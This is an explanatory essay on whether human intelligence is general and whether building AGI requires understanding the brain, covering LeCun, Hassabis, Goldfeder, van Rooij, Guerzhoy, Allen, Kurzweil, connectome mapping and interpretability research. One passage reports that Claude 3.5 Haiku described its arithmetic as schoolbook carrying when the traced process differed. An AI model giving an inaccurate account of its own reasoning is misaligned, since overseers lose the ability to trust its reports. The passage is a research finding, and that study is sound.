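In February 2025 LeCun told an audience in Paris that he disliked the term AGI because human intelligence is "quite specialized", according to the transcript in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. He went further in *EP20* of the podcast The Information Bottleneck, released that December. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him as saying that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that our feeling of being general is "simply an illusion".

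His example was chess, which he said people are terrible at. A typical position allows about 35 moves, so there are about 1.5 million (35⁴) ways to play the next four moves, two by each player. A computer can work through all of them, but a person can't remember nearly enough positions to do that and has to pick out a few promising lines.

Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns from. But he wrote that, in theory, a general system can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and that the human brain and today's large AI models are both approximately general in this sense. On the chess example, he accepted that Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, may not play perfectly, but found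 it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, let alone science and the 747. Elon Musk posted that Hassabis was right.

LeCun and Hassabis also disagree about when AGI will arrive, but mostly for other reasons. LeCun called people who expect it within a year or two delusional because he thinks language models can't learn how the physical world works. He thinks the hardest problem in AI is reaching the intelligence of a dog, and that going from there to a person is easier, a view close to Zador's about the mouse. According to Fortune (2026), Hassabis told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that there was a 50% chance of AGI within the decade, though not from models built exactly like today's. He too expects that something is missing, perhaps one or two breakthroughs.

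### What a brain could learn in principle

Hassabis's argument relies on the Turing machine, an imaginary computer that follows a fixed list of rules for reading and writing symbols on an unlimited paper tape. Alan Turing described it in 1936, modelling it on a person calculating with pencil and paper. He showed that a single Turing machine can carry out any computation that any other Turing machine can. A patient person with enough paper could also carry out any of these computations.

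But this standard is too easy to meet. The processor in a 1980s home computer would meet it if it had unlimited memory. Even the ability to learn almost anything in principle requires only a very simple program, which tests every possible short program in turn and keeps the first one that fits the data. It would eventually find any pattern that a short, quick program can produce. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ programs of just 100 bits, and testing a billion of them every second would take about 40 trillion years, so nobody would call this method intelligent.

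Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues make a similar reply. They doubt that brains are approximately Turing machines, but argue that it wouldn't matter if they were, because people have limited memory, time and attention and so can solve only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

### The case that people are specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues reject two common reasons for calling human intelligence general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do many different things, such as plan a journey, walk over rough ground and reason about abstract ideas. They answer that evolution made us good at what our ancestors needed, and that we then based our list of important abilities on what we're good at. Part of their evidence is Moravec's paradox, which suggests that the abilities that feel easy to us are the ones that have been evolving longest.

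The other reason is that a person can train for nearly any occupation, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They argue that if Magnus Carlsen represents the limit of human training in chess, and programmers can easily write something that plays far better, then he is good at chess only compared with other people. Many animals also do things that people can't do well, such as finding their way by echoes.

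Both examples show limits on how well people can do some tasks, but they don't show that there are many tasks people can't learn. Carlsen learned chess, and some blind people learn to navigate by echoes, although bats are much better at it. If "general" means being able to learn a very wide range of things to a useful level, losing to a chess program is no evidence that human intelligence isn't general.

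Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialists should win any competition for limited resources. A system that spreads a fixed amount of energy over an unlimited number of tasks has almost none for each. Ecologists find that species able to live in many environments lack the ideal set of traits for any one of them. In machine learning, training one network on tasks with conflicting demands can make it worse at all of them, a problem researchers call negative transfer. AlphaFold succeeded because its design and training data were chosen for proteins.

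The energy argument is weaker because tasks have things in common. A student learns to read once and uses that skill in both history and chemistry. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks at once can help if the tasks share an underlying structure. They also point out that some large AI models send each input to a specialised part of the network, which they count in favour of specialisation. But how a machine divides up tasks internally hardly matters to someone who wants to know whether one machine will be able to do most human work.

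The psychologist Steven Pinker reached a similar conclusion when GPT-3 was one of the leading language models. In a letter on his website, he defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. In his view, there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, since the same basketball play is clever if you want to win and stupid if you want to lose. He asked who would care whether the best self-driving car was also a good babysitter, and he expected "better and better gadgets" rather than AGI.

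Pinker also remarked that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs, except to show how well it could imitate them. People now use a single language model for both, and for programming as well. A system first trained only to predict text has proved useful for many other goals. Pinker's definition allows for this, but he did not anticipate it when he forecast separate gadgets. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini models, said in 2026 that he would probably have called such models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier. But The Decoder reports that he still finds them unable to learn from experience or make real breakthroughs.

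### A goal to replace AGI

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to stop aiming for AGI. They think a goal for the whole field must be achievable, consistent with its own wording and measurable. In their view, every popular definition of AGI fails to meet at least one of these requirements. They consider Hassabis's definition contradictory, for instance, because it uses the word "general" for the cognitive tasks that people do. They fault OpenAI's because testing a system on most economically valuable work would require an ever-growing set of benchmarks.

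They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns new tasks. They leave open how to decide which tasks are useful.

A system that can learn to beat people at everything they do would be AGI by any definition that counts learning to do the work. This goal is therefore more ambitious than AGI, and the argument that people are specialised does not show that it is far away. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they are quibbling over a word. They reply that researchers who believe people are general will try to imitate people, which is too narrow a goal. That worry about research priorities is reasonable, but it has no direct bearing on when AGI will arrive.

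Their proposal also favours certain methods. They recommend self-supervised learning and world models, which predict the consequences of actions and so let a system plan. They doubt that language models can manage long tasks, because these models produce text one token at a time and errors build up. If every token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of getting 100 in a row right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%,

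and the chance of getting 1,000 right is about 0.004%. But this calculation treats every error as final. A model that checks its work can correct a mistake, just as a person can go back and fix a slip in a long sum.

### No free lunch

Hassabis and his critics both refer to the "no free lunch" theorem. David Wolpert proved a version for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready proved one for search and optimisation in 1997. The exact result is stronger than the common summary, "no learner is best at everything", but less relevant to people than that summary suggests.

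In the version for learning, there is a finite list of possible inputs, each with one of k labels. A learner sees the correct labels of some inputs and has to guess the rest. Let F be the set of all complete labellings that agree with what the learner has seen. Let acc(A, f) be the share of the unseen inputs that learner A gets right if f is the true labelling. Then for every learner A,

(1 ÷ |F|) × Σ acc(A, f) = 1 ÷ k,

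where the sum runs over every f in F and |F| is the number of labellings in it. Averaged over all the possibilities, every learner does exactly as well as random guessing.

For example, suppose an island has four kinds of mushroom: small red, small white, large red and large white. You know that the small red kind is poisonous and the small white kind is safe. Anna assumes that colour matters, so she expects large red mushrooms to be poisonous and large white ones to be safe. Ben assumes that large mushrooms are the reverse of small ones. Each of the two large kinds could be poisonous or safe, so there are four possibilities.

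| Large red | Large white | Anna's correct guesses | Ben's correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous | Safe | 2 | 0 |
| Poisonous | Poisonous | 1 | 1 |
| Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 |
| Safe | Poisonous | 0 | 2 |
| **Average** | | **1** | **1** |

If all four possibilities are equally likely, Anna's approach has no advantage over Ben's, although it seems much more sensible. Suppose instead that colour is usually a reliable guide on real islands, so the first row has a probability of 70% and the others 10% each. Anna then averages 2 × 0.7 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.6 correct guesses, and Ben averages 0.1 + 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.4. The theorem still holds, but its average gives all four possibilities equal weight, so it doesn't describe these islands.

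Real problems are more like the second case. Nearly all the labellings in the theorem's average have no pattern. With two labels, a plain list takes one bit per input, and fewer than one labelling in a thousand can be described in at least 11 fewer bits, because there are too few short descriptions. A learner could only memorise a labelling without a pattern. The physical world, however, has regularities that carry over from one case to the next, and a learner that assumes the right ones can do well on an enormous variety of real problems.

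The theorem proves that every learner needs an inductive bias, but not that the right bias has to be narrow. It also doesn't help to show that people are specialised compared with machines. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of possible functions, but the same is true of every machine that anyone could build. Better evidence would be problems with a pattern that a practical machine can learn and people can't. Finding relationships in a table with thousands of columns is probably one of them.

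### Two ways to measure intelligence

"Universal intelligence", the term Hassabis used, has a mathematical definition. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, and Marcus Hutter published it in 2007. They started from the idea that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward is at most 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ. The formula defines an agent's intelligence as its average success across these environments, with much more weight on simple ones.

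An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Because the weights are so unequal, agents' scores can differ greatly, and the no-free-lunch result doesn't apply. The formula ranks agents without requiring any of them to be perfect, although Goldfeder and colleagues dismiss the definition as infeasible because no finite system can do well in every environment. The greater practical difficulty is that no program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can work out an exact score.

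Chess also counts as a simple environment under the formula, because a short program can encode the rules, even though playing well takes a huge amount of computation. A person therefore scores lower for being bad at chess, as LeCun would want. Legg and Hutter thought human intelligence "far too limited" to be the basis of a definition.

The AI researcher François Chollet offered a different measure in 2019. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a learner acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its priors (whatever it has before it starts), its experience and how hard it is to generalise. Generalisation is harder when the new tasks differ more from the ones it practised on. By this definition, a high level of skill isn't enough to show intelligence, because a designer could have built the skill in or produced it through a vast amount of practice.

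On this measure Carlsen looks much better. AlphaZero, which also taught itself Go, played about 44 million games of chess against itself in training. Someone who played 20 games a day for 50 years would play 365,000, less than a hundredth as many. The comparison isn't entirely fair to AlphaZero, which started with only the rules, while Carlsen had an evolved brain and centuries of published games to study. Chollet's definition has to include priors to account for this kind of head start. He designed the ARC-AGI tests, which involve solving unfamiliar puzzles from a few examples, to put the definition into practice.

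Chollet calls human intelligence general only "in a limited sense", so his view of the facts is not far from LeCun's. They differ on the target, since Chollet thinks researchers should compare machines with people and Goldfeder and colleagues do not. His definition fills a gap in theirs by accounting for how much experience a machine needs to learn a task. A machine that learns a task in an hour from 44 million simulated games is fast but uses experience inefficiently. That doesn't matter in chess, where a computer can quickly play more practice games, but it could be decisive for a job in which each attempt takes a month or a mistake harms a patient.

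### A proof that machines can't learn to be like us

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a much stronger claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They treat human intelligence as general and think this is why it is so hard to reproduce. The same person can play chess, work out why an opponent left angry, and later use the episode in a novel. They claim to have proved that no method of learning from data can in practice produce a human-like system, and conclude that anything engineers build in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind.

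They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, working under ideal conditions. Dr. Ingenia can collect perfect examples of situations together with what people might do in them, and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program, no longer than some given limit, that behaves at least slightly like a person. If s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ is the set of human-like behaviours in s, then program A has to satisfy

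Pr[A(s) is in Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| ÷ |B| + ε(n).

The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing. If 50 out of 1,000 possible behaviours would be human-like, guessing succeeds 5% of the time, and the program only has to do slightly better than that. The required margin over guessing, ε(n), can shrink as the situations' complexity, n, increases, but not too quickly. The learning method also doesn't have to work every time.

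To show that even this is too hard, they connect it to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives strings of bits, each paired with an answer of 0 or 1. It is guaranteed that either some short, efficient program predicts every answer correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the solver has to say which. Computer scientists have shown that, unless a widely held assumption in their field is false, this problem is intractable, meaning that the time needed to solve it grows unmanageably as the strings get longer.

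If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method that always worked, someone could feed it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance and test the program it produced. If the program beat guessing, the first case would be true, and otherwise the second would be. This would solve an intractable problem quickly, so no such learning method can exist.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024), of the University of Toronto, identifies a gap in this argument. Dr. Ingenia's method has to work on examples of human behaviour, but the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including an encryption function designed to have no detectable pattern. A method could learn human behaviour very well but fail on those examples, and it would then be no help with Perfect-vs-Chance. Van Rooij and colleagues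 instead proved that no efficient method can learn every pattern that an efficient program can produce, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with easier tasks. The mathematics doesn't depend on the examples being human, so the same steps would prove that no machine can learn to sort photographs by what they show in ImageNet, a well-known collection. Machines have been doing that since 2012. The steps would even prove that a machine can't learn to tell a bright picture from a dark one.

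Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess moves obey the rules of chess, and sentences mostly obey grammar. The networks that succeeded on ImageNet had a built-in assumption that suited natural images, and some other assumption may suit human behaviour equally well. To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and then show that no practical learner has a built-in assumption that suits it. Guerzhoy considers a possible shortcut based on people's ability to follow any procedure by hand, including one with unpredictable results. But people usually need pen and paper for that, and the intermediate steps they write down could make the procedure easy to learn.

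His objection seems decisive against the proof, but he doesn't claim to have proved the opposite, and learning human behaviour might still turn out to be intractable. Even a sound proof of intractability would not give a date for AGI, since it would describe how the difficulty grows as situations become more complicated, not how hard the task is at the level of complexity people actually face. Van Rooij and colleagues point out that impressive systems are compatible with their result as long as the performance fails to scale up. Researchers can test whether machines' performance scales up, and they don't need the proof to do so.

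Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from evolution. If no physical process could produce creatures with human language in a feasible amount of time, then either their appearance on Earth was an almost impossibly lucky event or the assumption behind the proofs of intractability is false. Shulman and Bostrom could not rule out such luck either. Evolution didn't learn from recordings of people, so its success shows at most that some route to human intelligence is feasible, not that Dr. Ingenia's is.

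Guerzhoy also reads LeCun's argument against language models as a claim about what they can learn from data. A big enough network could contain a model of the physical world, so the question is whether training on text can produce one.

### Matching people and beating them

If evolution gave people a peculiar set of abilities, some of them may be very hard to reproduce in a machine with a different design, and matching them all could take a long time. But the same premise implies that people are weak at tasks evolution didn't prepare them for, so a machine doesn't have to be very good to outperform them at those tasks. Pocket calculators overtook us at arithmetic without having any other part of our intelligence. Human specialisation would therefore be a reason to expect AGI to arrive late only if the tasks that define AGI are ones evolution prepared us for.

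Much paid cognitive work, such as auditing company accounts or writing software, seems to lie outside what humans evolved to do. By LeCun's reasoning, we should be as mediocre at these tasks as at chess. But people designed these occupations for other people to do, and most of them also draw on much older skills. An auditor has to add up figures and also notice when a manager is avoiding a question. A firm with a machine that was superhuman at arithmetic but hopeless at noticing evasion would find it extremely valuable and still need an auditor.

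How hard the older skills are for a machine depends partly on what it is trained on. A language model learns from what people have written as they persuaded, suspected and comforted each other, so it is trained on the human speciality from the start. Imitating people helps a machine match them, at least in the skills that people have put into words, though Goldfeder and colleagues see imitation as a limit on what machines could become.

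## Whether building a mind requires understanding the brain

The developers of language models trained networks on text without first working out how people persuade or reason, and the networks picked up some of these skills. In 2011 Allen and Greaves did not expect AI to get far this way. "Without having a scientifically deep understanding of cognition, we can't create the software", they wrote in *Technology Review*, in a passage that *Existential risk from AI* reproduces.

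### Allen and Greaves's argument

AI Impacts breaks the article into premises. Slightly condensed, they are:

1. AGI needs the right software as well as fast hardware.
2. There are three ways to get the software: explain scientifically how the brain thinks, copy a brain, or invent something equivalent from scratch.
3. Scientists are unlikely to explain the brain in enough detail by 2045, because they have barely started and breakthroughs in neuroscience come irregularly.
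4. Nobody is likely to copy a brain by 2045, because a scan shows the parts, and the copier also needs to know how each part behaves.
5. Nobody is likely to invent an equivalent by 2045, because AI research is a long way from one and isn't speeding up enough.
6. So AGI is unlikely by 2045.

Allen and Greaves based these premises on the complexity brake, the idea that deeper understanding gets harder to reach because scientists need increasingly specialised knowledge and must keep extending their theories in more complicated ways. They applied this idea to both AI research and neuroscience.

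If each of the three routes has an 80% chance of failing by 2045 and the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail, as the conclusion requires, is 0.8³, or about 51%. Allen and Greaves could answer that the failures aren't independent, because the same brake slows every route. If the routes all succeed or fail together, the probability is 80%. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether the brake slows the invention of AI as much as it slows the study of brains.

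AI Impacts considers the claims about speed the weak part of the argument. The article describes progress as slow and the distance as long, but it measures neither, so it can't show that researchers will miss a particular date.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil answered in the same magazine a week later. In *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), he complained that Allen and Greaves had ignored the book in which he had already addressed objections like theirs. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post on the site Al Fin, reprints his main points.

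Kurzweil's forecast relied on his law of accelerating returns, the claim that information technology improves exponentially. Allen and Greaves objected that such laws "work until they don't". Kurzweil compared technology to a gas, whose overall behaviour is very regular even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule. He also argued that when one technology reaches its limits, researchers look for another, as when vacuum tubes stopped shrinking and transistors replaced them. The comparison with a gas overstates the reliability of his forecast, because a gas has so many molecules that their irregularities average out, while Kurzweil counts only five basic technologies in the history of computing.

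Allen and Greaves had accepted that hardware might keep improving but doubted that software would keep up. Kurzweil cited a report to the US president about a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988, but took about a minute by 2003. Of that 43-million-fold improvement, a factor of about 1,000 came from faster hardware and about 43,000 from better algorithms. So software can improve faster than hardware, but in this case researchers already had a slow method to improve, and in 2011 nobody had one for AGI.

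Kurzweil responded to the claim that the brain is too complicated to explain by arguing that its design must repeat itself, because the genome is too small for every circuit to be unique. Myers had already objected to this argument in 2010. He agreed that the cortex repeats similar elements, but he thought each neuron was "as unique as a snowflake" and that the differences matter even though the genome doesn't specify them. Both can be right about the brain, but they disagree about how many of those differences an engineer would have to reproduce.

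Kurzweil also said he had never proposed simulating a whole brain from the bottom up without understanding it. He wanted researchers to study the types of neuron, learn how the functional modules connect, and use the resulting methods to speed up AI. Cannon, by contrast, defended copying the brain without understanding it. He accepted that a scan would have to capture changes in the brain over time as well as its structure, and he saw functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) as a sign that scanners would be able to record those changes. But fMRI tracks blood flow, which lags behind neural activity by seconds, and each point in the image averages over an enormous number of neurons.

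Kurzweil's best point, which he made only briefly, was that much of AI had progressed without much insight into how the brain does the same things. A commenter on the forum thread *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule* similarly complained that Allen was too focused on replicating human intelligence. If inventors can build a mind from scratch, without a theory of the brain, the difficulty of neuroscience is no reason to expect them to be slow.

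### How far a wiring map goes

Copying a brain is the route on which researchers can most easily measure their progress, because they can count what they have mapped.

| Nervous system | Year of the map | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 1986 | 302 | About 7,000 |
| Brain of an adult fruit fly | 2024 | About 139,000 | About 50 million |
| A cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex | 2025 | About 84,000 | About 520 million |
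| Human brain | None yet | 86 billion | At least 100 trillion |

John White, Sydney Brenner and two colleagues published the connectome of the worm C. elegans, a map of the connections between its neurons, in 1986. Forty years later, nobody has a simulation that reproduces everything the worm does. In 2024 a team in Beijing simulated 136 of its neurons together with a body, and the virtual worm zigzagged towards food much as a real one does. The map doesn't give the strengths of the connections, so the team had to adjust them until the network's activity resembled a real worm's.

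In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues at Princeton stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs, about a quarter of the 302 × 301 possible ones. The responses often differed from predictions based on the wiring map. One reason is that the map also leaves out signals carried by chemicals that drift to cells the releasing neuron has no synapse with.

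Biologists have tried for longer to explain an even smaller circuit, the about 30 neurons that produce the rhythms that move a lobster's or crab's stomach. They have a complete wiring diagram, but after decades of study they still can't fully explain how the circuit works, according to a passage from Matthew Cobb's book *The Idea of the Brain* that Byrnes quotes. The same neuron can behave very differently in two animals. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated about 20 million versions of a simplified form of the circuit, with different connection strengths and cell properties. Hundreds of thousands of them produced a rhythm like a real lobster's.

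Because so many combinations of strengths fit the behaviour, it is hard to work out the strengths from the behaviour alone. But anyone who only wants the rhythm can use any of those combinations.

Fly researchers have had more success. In 2024 Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a model of the fly's visual system from earlier maps of it. They left open what the maps don't show, such as how quickly each type of neuron responds, and assumed that neurons of the same type share the same values. The model then had 734 unknown numbers for a network of tens of thousands of neurons. They trained the network to detect motion in videos, because the real circuit detects motion. Afterwards the model's neurons responded much as real ones had in 26 earlier studies.

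Researchers had learned less from a map alone. Cobb describes a 2017 map of a motion-detecting circuit in the fly that showed which synapses excite and which inhibit, but researchers still couldn't tell from it which of two rival theories, both more than 50 years old, is correct. Lappalainen's team could predict so much partly because they knew the circuit's function was to detect motion. Nobody could write down an equivalent function for a patch of human prefrontal cortex.

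Philip Shiu and colleagues modelled nearly the whole fly brain in 2024 without training it on any task. Every neuron followed the same simple rule for firing, and the researchers estimated the strength of each connection by counting synapses. When they activated the sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted neurons that make a fly start feeding. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems, where Shiu works, connected this model to a simulated body and announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly.

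Calling the fly "uploaded" is an overstatement. The model's map covers the brain but not the nerve cord that organises a fly's leg movements, so the detailed control of walking had to come from somewhere else. The model's synapses also don't change with experience, as a real fly's do when it learns. A convincing upload would have to behave like a fly in situations its makers had not prepared for, and ideally like the particular fly whose brain they scanned.

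Unlike the fly map, the 2025 mouse map comes with recordings of about 75,000 of its neurons, which researchers made while the mouse watched videos, before they sliced the tissue. They can therefore compare what a neuron did with what it connects to. Other members of the project trained an artificial network on recordings of this kind, without a wiring map, and it predicted how neurons would respond to new videos. So researchers can sometimes imitate what brain tissue does without a map or an explanation of how it works.

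The images of that cubic millimetre take up about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ bytes. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so imaging all of it in the same way would produce

1.6 × 10¹⁵ × 1.2 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.9 × 10²¹ bytes,

or nearly two billion terabytes. Storage and scanning may well get cheap enough for that. The worm suggests that they are not the only obstacle, because its map has fitted on an ordinary computer since the 1980s.

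### Neuroscience on a computer chip

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording asked whether neuroscientists' methods would work on a system that people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they studied the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and reconstructed the wiring of its 3,510 transistors, or electronic switches, so they had a perfect connectome (a complete wiring map) and could record every transistor at every moment. They used three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours".

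Neuroscientists often learn what a part of the brain does by seeing what goes wrong without it. Jonas and Kording tried this on a microprocessor, disabling its transistors one at a time and checking whether each of three games still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 affected only one or two games. These transistors do simple operations that some games need and others don't, but a researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that some of them were specialized for *Donkey Kong*.

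Other methods were misleading in similar ways. The activity of some transistors tracked the brightness of the most recently drawn dot on the screen, much as a neuron's might in the visual cortex, although these transistors had no special role in producing the picture. The methods found many patterns in the data, a few of which corresponded to real features such as the chip's clock. But they did not reveal what a computing student would learn about how the chip fetches an instruction, carries it out and stores the result.

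Brains may be easier to understand than chips in some respects. A chip reuses the same few parts for everything, while damage to different brain areas impairs recognisably different abilities. Neuroscientists can also design experiments to test a particular theory. The result also rests on only three games, a very small sample of behaviour. Still, it makes it hard to believe that more data of the same kind will by itself explain the brain.

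The experiment also supports one of Cannon's points, though it supports Allen too. The reconstructed chip ran *Donkey Kong* and the other games from its wiring diagram alone, without anyone having to explain how. This worked because transistors are switches and engineers know exactly how switches behave, but neuroscientists don't have that knowledge of neurons.

### When neuroscientists expect to understand the brain

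The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London, asked 12 researchers how long it would take to understand the brain and how anyone would know (*Will we ever understand the brain?*, 2025). None gave a year. Three answered "never" and two did not expect it in their lifetimes. Most of the rest thought complete understanding unlikely or impossible, or said the answer depends on what "understanding" means.

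Neuroscientists differ widely on what would count as understanding the brain. Botond Roska thinks researchers may one day understand what circuits do at the level of single cells, but would then have to investigate every gene and protein and how they interact. Arjun Bharioke would be happy if he could look at a group of connected neurons and make a good guess about what they will do next, but he says there aren't yet even general rules for guessing. He would not accept a working replica as understanding. Peter Dayan puts the chance of a complete account at "essentially zero", but would settle for a coarse model that answers most of his questions, such as which psychiatric treatment will work.

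Dileep George, who works on AI at DeepMind, thinks understanding the brain will involve first building systems that generalise and learn from little data as people do, and then matching them to the brain's circuits. Ehud Ahissar also sees building as a way to understand, because when a machine fails, researchers learn that the theory behind it contains a mistake. On either view, something close to AGI could arrive before the scientific account that Allen thought it required.

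Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists about emulation, which means running a copy of a brain on a computer, and published the results in 2025. The median estimates for the first successful emulation were about 2045 for a worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a person. In 2011, a neurobiologist with 28 years of experience had already written on Boing Boing that he respected Kurzweil but disagreed with his timetable for uploading minds.

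Going by these answers, AGI would be about a century away if it depended on emulating a human brain, but few people who expect AGI soon think it does.

### Byrnes on building without full understanding

In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes shared neuroscientists' pessimism about understanding the brain. He doubted that anyone would fully explain even the simplest worm's nervous system in the foreseeable future, and he agreed that explaining every calculation in a human brain sounded like it would take centuries. But he had a "gut feeling", which he admitted was not very well justified, that AGI might be only a few decades away.

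He expects brains to be so hard to explain partly because of an experiment with electronics. In 1996 Adrian Thompson used a computer version of natural selection to design a circuit on a reconfigurable chip. The circuit had to tell a high tone from a low one. After thousands of generations it did so with just 37 components, which seemed far too few. It depended on electrical quirks of that particular chip. Some components had no connection to the output, but the circuit stopped working properly without them. Natural selection can exploit quirks like this too, and a neuron has many more of them than a transistor does.

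An engineer can write a few lines of code to tell two tones apart without explaining how Thompson's circuit does it. Byrnes makes the same point about the lobster's stomach. Its neurons work in a horribly complicated way, but they produce a rhythm that he could program in one line. He argues that for any circuit that helps an animal survive, there should be some intelligible account of what it does and why that helps, because animals survive by exploiting regularities in their surroundings.

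The economist Robin Hanson had argued similarly, using the example of artificial ears, which about 200,000 people had when he wrote. The devices convert sound into signals the brain can use, without simulating the tissue and fluid of a real ear. A person with one real ear could probably tell the difference, but the result is good enough for most practical purposes.

Byrnes is most confident about the cortex, which he thinks runs a fairly uniform procedure for learning and prediction. He is much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus. Evolution would have kept an instinct that helped our ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and harmed them in 499, even though there would be no tidy explanation of what it is for. This is why he thinks the basis of human intelligence will be easier to understand than the whole design of a worm's nervous system. People can list what they want from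 human intelligence, such as conversation and new inventions, but nobody has a list of everything that helps a worm reproduce. A commenter pointed out that this compares part of what a human brain does with everything a worm's does, and Byrnes agreed that the worm is far simpler on a like-for-like comparison.

Byrnes gives good reasons to think that a builder can ignore most of the brain's biology, but we can't infer from them how long it will take to find the part that matters, even if that part is simple. His estimate of a "few decades" also depends on his belief that researchers already vaguely understand how the cortex learns.

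### Networks that work without an explanation

Artificial neural networks provide a direct test of whether builders need to understand what they build. Developers can examine these networks in far more detail than neuroscientists can examine a brain. They know the exact strength of every connection, and they can record the activity of every unit, change any of them, and rerun the same computation.

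Even a tiny network can take work to explain. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied one that had learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. Given 100 and 50, it had to answer 37. A programmer would write this in one line, but the network had learned to treat each number as an angle on a circle and combine the angles with trigonometry. Nobody had designed that method, and the researchers had to analyze the trained network to discover it.

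Large language models are far harder to understand. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the steps by which the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model produced particular answers. They reported that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of what was happening. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of units estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one, which didn't match the process the researchers had traced.

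So people can build a system that does arithmetic, writes programs and holds a conversation even if they can't explain how it does these things. This refutes Allen and Greaves's claim that building such software first requires a deep scientific understanding of cognition, at least for the abilities these systems have. One of Allen's examples of what AI lacked was the ability to infer that a tightrope walker must have excellent balance. Language models have made inferences like that for several years.

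It also explains why the complexity brake has slowed AI less than Allen and Greaves expected. The brake applies to theories, which get harder to extend as they get more detailed. Developers can often make a more capable network by training a bigger one for longer on more data, and let training determine the details. As a result, they can't reliably predict when the network will fail.

The developers did need to know how to arrange the units, what the network should predict and how to adjust its connections after an error. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series just finished*, Byrnes compares understanding the brain well enough to build brain-like AGI to knowing how to train a network to recognise images. In this analogy, understanding the brain completely would be like also being able to explain everything the trained network does.

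Trained networks are better evidence for the general principle than for Byrnes's own forecast. According to a summary of *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, his 2026 revision of the series, he doesn't consider today's language models AGI and thinks their "book smarts" hide large gaps in their ability to plan and carry out long tasks on their own. If he is right, builders still lack at least one important idea about learning. They might get it from studying the cortex, or find it by trial and error without studying the brain.

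## What machines built unlike brains can and cannot do

Zador thought AI needed much more from neuroscience than one idea about learning. In 2019 he wrote that to build a machine that can do what people do, "we will need to build it according to the same design principles" as the brain. He thought a machine with a different design might outdo people in some ways, as an aeroplane outdoes a bird, but would probably not match the full range of human abilities. Companies have since built very capable machines that differ from brains in most respects, so his prediction can now be checked.

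### How a language model differs from a brain

Most language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises these lists in a series of layers. In each layer, a step called attention lets a token draw on the tokens before it. Take the sentence "Anna poured the milk into the glass and drank it." When the network processes "it", it gives every earlier token a score for relevance, then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

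share of a token = exp(its score) ÷ Σ exp(score),

where the sum runs over all the tokens. If "milk" scores 3, "glass" scores 1 and the rest are negligible, "milk" gets e³ ÷ (e³ + e¹), or about 88%. The list of numbers for "it" then takes on mostly information about milk. Nobody programs the scores, because the network learns how to calculate them in training.

A transformer can retrieve the exact wording of any part of a document many thousands of words long, whereas people remember the gist. For each token, signals in a transformer pass once from the first layer to the last, while the cortex has many loops that send signals back to earlier areas. The transformer does have a kind of loop, because each token it generates becomes part of its input.

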